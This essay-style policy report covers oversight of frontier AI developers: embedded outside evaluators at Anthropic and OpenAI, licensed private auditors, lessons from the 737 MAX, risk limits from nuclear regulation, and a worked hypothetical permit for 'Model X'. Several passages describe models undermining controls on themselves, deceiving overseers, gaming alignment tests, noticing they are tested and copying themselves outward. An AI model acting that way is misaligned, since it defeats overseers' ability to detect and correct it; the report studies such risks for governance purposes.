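Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, and that it can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still make redactions, as it did in November. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises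 in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR has little trouble meeting the financial requirement because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly seven times CAISSI's regular yearly allocation. Accenture, however, has had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to large businesses. A firm of Accenture's size doesn't depend on one partner, but a decision maker reading its findings should know about the relationship.

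In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' inner workings). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessors' work on model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols also provide for discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

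Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longer of two pilots whose terms are public. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning could detect it.

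Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for its own pilot, which began in early December and lasts six weeks:

- **Access:** its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' reasoning before they answer. They can see some of the company's alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
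- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest.
- **Money:** Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
- **Disputes:** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The board committee gets the full findings.

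The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had deceived its overseers, the board committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't, even though staff might already be using that model to build the next one. The terms don't provide for telling a government either.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and accepts that the pilot may satisfy the White House accord, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the stronger pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be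 a better test of whether OpenAI is retreating.

The next table compares the developer's power over what each checker publishes.

| Arrangement | Redact | Delay | Veto | What the checker may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired assessors at OpenAI, 2025 contract terms | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | In effect, yes | Whatever OpenAI approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, any non-public information | No such right announced | No | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it |
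| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes, confidential information | OpenAI can request it | No general veto announced | The conditions and limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can request it | OpenAI can request it | Only for results about internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

METR used another procedure for its report on four companies in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and it then wrote the public version. Covering several companies at once makes it harder for any one to hide a bad result, because readers would notice if it alone withheld a basic fact.

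Embedded assessors who share an office with the people they assess may come to adopt those people's views, and the company can decline to renew the arrangement. Deep access also makes assessors a target for attackers. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the work on the developer's own machines reduces this risk but lets the developer control the assessor's tools.

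Staffing does not have to be an obstacle. METR's eleven-week study took about 28 person-weeks. Two such studies a year at each of five developers would take about 275 person-weeks, or roughly six people working full time. But METR's study covered only one subject, and a full review would also need specialists in biology, cybersecurity and the developer's own procedures.

### Private bodies with a government licence

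Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a market in which private bodies check AI developers. A government commission would license several bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use.

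In return, a certified developer would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) over its customers' misuse of a model. For example, a victim of a fraud carried out with a certified company's chatbot couldn't sue the company. Ball compares this to the telephone network, since nobody expects a telephone company to compensate people cheated by a caller. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. It also wouldn't cover harm from a company's own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped during testing.

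Developers might flock to the most lenient body. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a body that certified careless ones. This could work with many developers and bodies, but there are only about five frontier developers. One body might certify most of them, and the commission might hesitate to expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits because of one bad audit. To keep the bodies independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked for a developer off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry.

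The exchange also weakens the deterrent effect of liability. Ball offers a version in which full protection stops at a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the protection could end altogether. That version looks better for catastrophic risks. But a developer could still proceed without a certificate and accept the risk of liability, so a legislature that wanted a veto would have to add one.

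In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that any kind of certification is difficult because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. A model might score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to beat that test. Financial auditors have accounting rules that took generations to develop, but an AI auditor in 2026 would often have to rely on judgement. Cotra thinks auditing is a valuable goal but wants the evidence made public first, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Heavy redactions slow that process, whether or not they also raise doubts about a particular report.

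### Boeing's 737 MAX

American aviation has relied on delegated review for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how it can fail. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on the government's behalf while the manufacturer still pays them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

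The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where a faulty reading from one sensor could make it move the stabiliser repeatedly, by 2.5 degrees each time.

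Some FAA test pilots and flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training airline pilots needed told the inspector general they hadn't known. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

Boeing also had evidence that its safety assessment was too optimistic in assuming that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about this test and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

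Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing changed the software, which now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they detect a problem. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, and punishes managers who interfere with them. It also requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS, and the FAA to review critical new design features before delegating their approval.

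METR's staff at Anthropic are in a stronger position than Boeing's representatives were, because another organisation employs them and they can publish. But independence alone wouldn't have solved the problem of the 2016 change, which left the assessment describing an earlier version of MCAS than the one the aircraft flew with. A developer that retrains a model every day could easily end up with a similarly outdated assessment. A permission should therefore list the assumptions it depends on. If the developer changes any of them, it should have to tell every official and assessor who relied on the old version, and stop relying on the permission until they have reassessed it.

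### How many unsafe plans get through

No reviewer catches everything. Suppose developers submit 20 plans, of which 2 are unsafe. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of unsafe plans and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. On average:

| | Submitted | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Safe plans | 18 | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| Total | 20 | 3.4 | 16.6 |

The unsafe share falls from 10 per cent of the plans submitted to about 2.4 per cent of those passed (0.4 ÷ 16.6). The reviewer also stops 1.8 safe plans. These are more than half of all the plans stopped, so developers will often be right when they complain about a refusal.

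A second, equally good reviewer could examine the plans that passed. If its mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, it would cut the unsafe share to about 0.5 per cent but also stop another 1.6 good plans. If it relied on the same evidence and always agreed with the first, it would change nothing. The second reviewer could instead hear appeals from developers whose plans the first had stopped. That would let through 1.6 more good plans but also 0.3 more unsafe ones, raising the unsafe share to about 3.9 per cent. Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a delay.

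The results also depend on how many plans are unsafe to begin with. If 10 of the 20 were unsafe, the same reviewer would approve 2 of them along with 9 safe ones, so 18 per cent of approved plans would be unsafe. If flaws became harder to find and the reviewer caught only 40 per cent of unsafe plans, the unsafe share of approved plans in the original example would rise from 2.4 per cent to about 7 per cent. A review that works well today could therefore become inadequate as models grow more capable.

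Nobody knows the error rates for reviews of frontier AI. A regulator could estimate them by giving reviewers practice files with deliberate faults, such as a missing log or a filter that skips some traffic. If a team found 16 out of 20 faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 56 and 94 per cent. The test would be a weaker guide to how well the team finds kinds of faults that the regulator hadn't thought to plant.

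## Setting the acceptable risk and reaching a decision

Once reviewers have checked the evidence, the decision maker still has to judge how much risk is too much. Most AI developers have never stated a clear limit. Regulators of nuclear power and chemical plants published their limits, and the reasons for them, decades ago.

### How other industries set their limits

Britain's figures came out of a public inquiry into plans for a nuclear power station at Sizewell. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Until then, officials had mostly left the subject to experts. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988. It invited comments, published them all, and revised the document in 1992, after the inquiry into a power station at Hinkley Point had examined it closely.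 HSE wrote it for general readers because it thought the people who bear a risk should help to judge whether it is tolerable.

HSE sorts risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't usually ask for more precautions. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that people will live with the risk for its benefits, provided that someone controls it and keeps trying to reduce it.

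| Limit | Chance per year | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Most a worker should face | 1 in 1,000 of dying | About the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| Most a member of the public should face | 1 in 10,000 of dying | Ten times lower than for workers, and similar to the risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 of dying | The Hinkley Point inquiry proposed it, and HSE thought new stations could broadly achieve it |
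| Top of the broadly acceptable band | 1 in 1,000,000 of dying | Similar to the risk of electrocution at home |
| Most a major industrial site should pose | 1 in 5,000 of an accident that kills 50 or more | A political judgement about Canvey Island |

The last figure appears in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Parliament had discussed the danger from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers decided that the danger was just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its limit on that decision. HSE warned that the figure might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, and treats all these limits as guidelines.

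Limits on individual risk would be a poor guide for AI. If a model were certain to kill 8,000 people a year, with the risk spread evenly across the world's 8 billion people, each person's annual risk would be only one in a million. AI therefore needs a limit based on how many people a single event could kill, like the one for Canvey Island.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the Canvey Island figure to accidents of other sizes. It assumed that an accident with twice as many deaths should be half as likely. The upper limit for an accident that kills at least *N* people is then 0.01/*N* a year, or 1 in 10,000 for 100 deaths and 1 in 100 million for a million deaths. For 1,000 deaths the limit is 1 in 100,000. The safety-case sketch by Buhl and her co-authors used a limit of 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times stricter.

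The same guidance explains how to test whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The operator asks what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. It must adopt any reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For risks near the bottom of the tolerable band, that might mean spending up to £1 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm. For risks near the top, the guidance mentions a suggested ratio of ten to one.

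Some people disagree that a regulator should demand further reductions in risk once it is below a fixed limit. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping a similar duty, to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation protection rules. The NRC's chairman said this would remove "unnecessary ambiguity", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that workers and the public would receive more radiation so that the industry could save money.

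The NRC also has goals for accidents. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes how an advisory committee called for them in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The commission tested a set of goals for two years and adopted the final version in 1986. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living within a mile of the reactor. A similar goal covers cancer within ten miles. The commission added a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, and later endorsed a benchmark of once in 10,000 years for serious damage to the core.

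The NRC uses these numbers to judge whether its detailed regulations are strict enough. It does not license reactors by the numbers, because it considers the estimates too uncertain, and a company gets its licence mainly by following the regulations.

### Choosing a limit for AI

A decision maker could set the same kind of probability limit for AI by naming a catastrophe and the highest yearly chance of it she would accept. People could then argue about the figure. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its standards. But if the NRC couldn't rely on probability estimates for reactors, which engineers understand much better, a regulator could hardly use them to license AI models.

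Most developers use a capability limit instead. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that capability serves as a proxy for risk. Testers can check whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, but nobody can directly measure the chance of an attack. However, the danger also depends on who can use the model, and the test result would be the same whether it had 50 vetted users or 500 million anonymous ones.

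A stand-in can also be much stricter or weaker than intended. NRC staff spent years trying to define the "large release" in their guideline. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve, and the commission let them stop trying. They could tell because they had methods for estimating how many people a release would kill. Similar methods for AI are still at an early stage, so a capability limit could be too strict or too weak by just as much without anyone knowing.

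A safety margin helps with smaller errors. The EU's code of practice calls for a margin that allows for a model that improves after testing, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and attackers who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often omit this margin.

The decision maker could also compare the step with what would happen without it. One rule in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. AI companies variously compare a new model with their previous one, a competitor's or a world without such models, and the result can depend on which comparison they choose. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each comparison looks harmless while the total danger grows. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, the danger could reach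 almost seven times its starting level after twenty steps (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

These methods work better together. Koessler and colleagues (2024), cited in the review, suggest setting a probability limit first, using it to choose capability limits, and then relying mainly on the capability limits in individual decisions. If a legislature adopted this approach, I would add a rule that comparisons with rivals should only help to choose between options that already meet the probability limit. Someone other than the developer should set that limit, as the FAA does for American aircraft.

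### What 30,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a legislature sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an event in which an AI model helps to kill at least 100 people. This matches the extended Canvey Island figure. As with the stricter limit in the safety-case sketch, nobody could confirm this limit by waiting to see whether the event happens, but testers can attack a safeguard many times.

The statisticians' rule of three generalises the earlier calculation for Model X's 3,000 tests. If *n* independent, representative attempts all fail, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, because the chance of no successes, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 per cent when the true rate *p* is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts succeed, the testers therefore need about 30,000 attempts without a success. At 20 minutes each, that takes 10,000 hours,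 or about a year's work for five people. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 47,000 attempts in total to support the same claim.

The result is an upper limit, not a best guess. The Open University says that one-in-a-million risk estimates are often upper limits too, and that the actual risk is probably much lower and could be zero.

Nor is a rate per attempt the same as a risk per year. The yearly risk is roughly

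attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success leads to catastrophe.

With 1,000 serious attempts a year and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If every success led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be nearly a thousand times the limit. If only one success in 1,000 did, the risk would be at the limit. The 30,000 tests measure only the success rate. Somebody has to estimate the number of attempts and the share of successes that lead to catastrophe from intelligence reports, past attacks and expert opinion.

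The tests are seldom representative either. Real attackers may have more time or different skills, and once one of them shares a method that works, the success rate can jump from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. Automated testing makes it practical to run 30,000 attempts, but a program may keep trying things that no person would try and miss things that a person would think of. The model may also detect that it is being tested, and a perfect score might only mean that the testers weren't good enough.

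### A decision on Model X

The developer of Model X, the imaginary model with a biological weapons filter, now wants to offer it to the general public for a year. The developer has closed the gap that let some traffic skip the filter, and an outside assessor has confirmed the repair. Testers have since tried 30,000 times to beat the filter and failed every time. A regulator must apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. All the figures that follow are invented.

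She starts by dividing up the limit, because it covers every way X could cause the catastrophe. She gives a quarter each to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and keeps a quarter for dangers nobody has listed. In 1985, the NRC's advisory committee wanted a finer division, with no single issue taking up more than about a tenth of a goal. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to add them up.

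The limit for biological weapons is therefore 1 in 40,000 a year. The regulator's advisers expect 1,000 serious attempts a year if X is open to everyone. They think one in 1,000 successful attempts would lead to a catastrophe, because an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills. General release could carry a risk as high as 1 in 10,000 a year, four times the limit. If the developer offered X only to 200 vetted hospitals and laboratories, the advisers would expect about ten attempts a year, and the risk would fall to 1 in a million.

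She has no such calculation for cyberattacks or loss of control, so she uses capability limits. Assessors tried X without its safeguards on ten tasks, such as shutting down a simulated power grid and copying itself to an outside computer. X finished none of them but got halfway through two. She accepts this for now. But X might finish those two tasks after its next update, so she decides that no permission should last more than six months.

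The developer has also filed a long and persuasive safety case. Ziosi and colleagues warn that because engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, relying on one could create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with very serious effects. The regulator therefore uses the case as evidence about the dangers it covers. Even a very good case doesn't entitle the developer to any of the quarter she kept for unlisted dangers.

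Next she asks what more the developer could do. A second filter would cost $20 million a year and halve the biological risk. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion on average, the filter would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year under general release, so the developer should install it. Under limited release it would prevent only $500,000 a year. The cost would be 40 times the benefit, above HSE's suggested ratio of ten, so she doesn't require the filter yet.

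Delay also has a cost. Suppose general release would bring the public $2 billion of benefits a year, and limited release $800 million. Holding back general release for six months would then cost the public $600 million and avoid a catastrophe risk of about 1 in 20,000. Avoiding that risk is worth $50 million if a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, which is far less than the delay costs. If a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, as in the earlier example of private gain and shared loss, avoiding the risk is worth $5 billion, far more than the delay costs.

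Nobody knows which figure is closer, which is why Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such decisions. The regulator uses the risk limit to decide whether general release can go ahead now, and the cost of delay to decide how hard to work at shortening the delay. If $30 million of extra testing could cut the wait from six months to three, it would save $300 million of benefits.

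The developer objects that a rival will probably release a similar model anyway. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival does so immediately, and that everyone who would have misused X turns to the rival's model instead. Refusing general release would then prevent only 40 per cent of the risk, or about 1 in 50,000 over six months. That reduction is still worthwhile, and the rival could use the same argument to get its own limit relaxed. The regulator can also give hospitals and public health laboratories early access to X so they can prepare, and tell the rival's regulator what she has found.

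If the rival's model were much less safe, and people used it only because they couldn't get X, refusing X might increase the total danger. HSE's framework allows an otherwise unacceptable risk when there are exceptional reasons. But an exception here would change a limit that the legislature set, so the regulator should ask the legislature to make it.

She allows limited release with conditions and tells the developer that general release is "not yet" possible. She would have refused if the developer had asked to publish X's weights, because anyone could then remove the filter.

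| Decision | When to use it | What would lead to it for general release of X |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The risk is so low that ordinary legal duties are enough | Several kinds of evidence put the total risk below 1 in a million a year, and limited release has revealed no serious surprises |
| Yes, with conditions | The risk is within the limit as long as certain assumptions hold | 120,000 representative attempts fail, or better identity checks cut serious attempts from 1,000 to 250 a year; X still fails the ten tasks |
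| Not yet | Specific missing evidence could show that the risk is within the limit | The present position: the tests are too few, and nobody has tested attacks that use several accounts |
| No | No safeguard or test in prospect could bring the risk within the limit | X can help an expert create a new disease, and testers keep getting past every version of the filter |

Either piece of evidence in the second row would bring the biological risk down to 1 in 40,000. A serious surprise could lead the regulator to reverse its approval, even for limited release. If criminals were buying stolen hospital accounts, for example, the estimate of ten attempts a year would no longer hold, and the regulator would have to go back to "not yet".

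Whoever decides "not yet" should list the missing evidence and set a date for the next decision. Otherwise the developer faces a refusal it can't appeal. HSE calls the habit of asking for ever more information "paralysis by analysis". Outright bans are rare in its experience, because companies can usually find a way to control a danger. One exception was the chemical 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that was very difficult to keep out of workers' bodies.

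### Conditions that a regulator can enforce

A condition is enforceable if an outsider can tell whether the developer has broken it and everyone knows what will happen if it has. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise. The permission for Model X could set more exact conditions than that.

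| Condition | What the developer must do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Serve no more than 200 vetted organisations | It closes the extra accounts and pays a fine for each |
| Monitoring | Run all traffic through the filter, and let an assessor send 100 disguised dangerous requests a week | One useful answer stops biology requests until the assessor understands the failure |
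| Incidents | Report serious incidents within 24 hours and near misses within a week | Concealment suspends the permission |
| Expiry | Apply for renewal two months before the six months end | Access ends on the expiry date |
| Withdrawal | Show every three months that it can close all access within four hours | It may not add customers until it passes |

Staged access reduces the harm a model can do, but the regulator may learn less from it than she hopes. Over six months, 200 vetted customers might make five serious attempts to misuse the model. Even if the filter blocked all five, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 45 per cent on that evidence alone. So the developer has to keep testing while the first customers use the model.

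Monitoring has a similar weakness. Ziosi and colleagues describe it mainly as a way to detect and escalate problems, which reduces risk only if someone acts on the warning in time. The weekly requests test both the filter and the response. If the filter really lets through 1 in 10,000 such requests, the chance of a failure is about 1 per cent in any one week and 23 per cent over six months. A single failure therefore doesn't prove that the whole permission was a mistake, but it should stop the dangerous part of the service and start an investigation.

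Six months is very short compared with terms in other industries. ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports a proposal that would make 40-year renewals of reactor licences possible. X needs a much shorter term because it may get new tools every month. If the regulator is late with a renewal, she could extend limited access once, for 30 days, as long as no trigger for withdrawal has occurred. The extension should not allow more customers or new uses.

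Withdrawal needs planning because customers come to depend on a model. If a hospital uses X to check prescriptions and withdrawing it would endanger patients, the regulator will be reluctant to withdraw it even when she should. The hospital should therefore keep a way to work without X, and the regulator should be able to switch off one function while leaving the rest running. She might, for example, block questions about viruses but let the prescription checks continue.

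Finally, the regulator publishes her reasons within two weeks, with secret details removed. They include the limit, her estimates, the strongest disagreement among her advisers and the evidence that would change her mind. The developer can appeal against a refusal or a condition. People whom the model puts at risk should also be able to appeal against an approval, or the regulator will hear far more complaints about too much caution than about too little. An urgent restriction stays in force during an appeal, but the appeal body should decide within a month.

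### When a permission goes stale

A permission can become outdated long before it expires. HSE tells its staff to review past decisions because new knowledge, technology or public concern can make old precautions inadequate. As with the 737 MAX, the clearest warning is a difference between the system that assessors tested and the one that people are using. Other signs are a new method of attack, tests that have become too easy to measure the latest version's abilities, and a monitor that raises fewer alarms even though use has grown. Fewer alarms may mean that the monitor has improved people's behaviour or that it no longer detects problems.

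Changes need to be checked together as well as separately. Suppose that four months after the decision, the filter's success rate hasn't changed, but criminals have bought stolen accounts and serious attempts have risen from 10 to 60 a year. The developer has also connected X to a tool that designs and orders DNA, and advisers now think that one successful attempt in 100 would lead to a catastrophe, instead of one in 1,000.

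| | When granted | More attempts only | New tool only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Successes that lead to catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Yearly biological risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 167,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

Either change alone would leave the risk below the regulator's limit of 1 in 40,000, but together they raise it to more than twice that limit. The developer's security team might know only about the stolen accounts and its product team only about the new tool, so each could honestly report that X was still within the limit. The permission should therefore name one person at the company who must recalculate the whole risk after any significant change, and disconnect the tool or close the affected accounts if the risk exceeds the limit.
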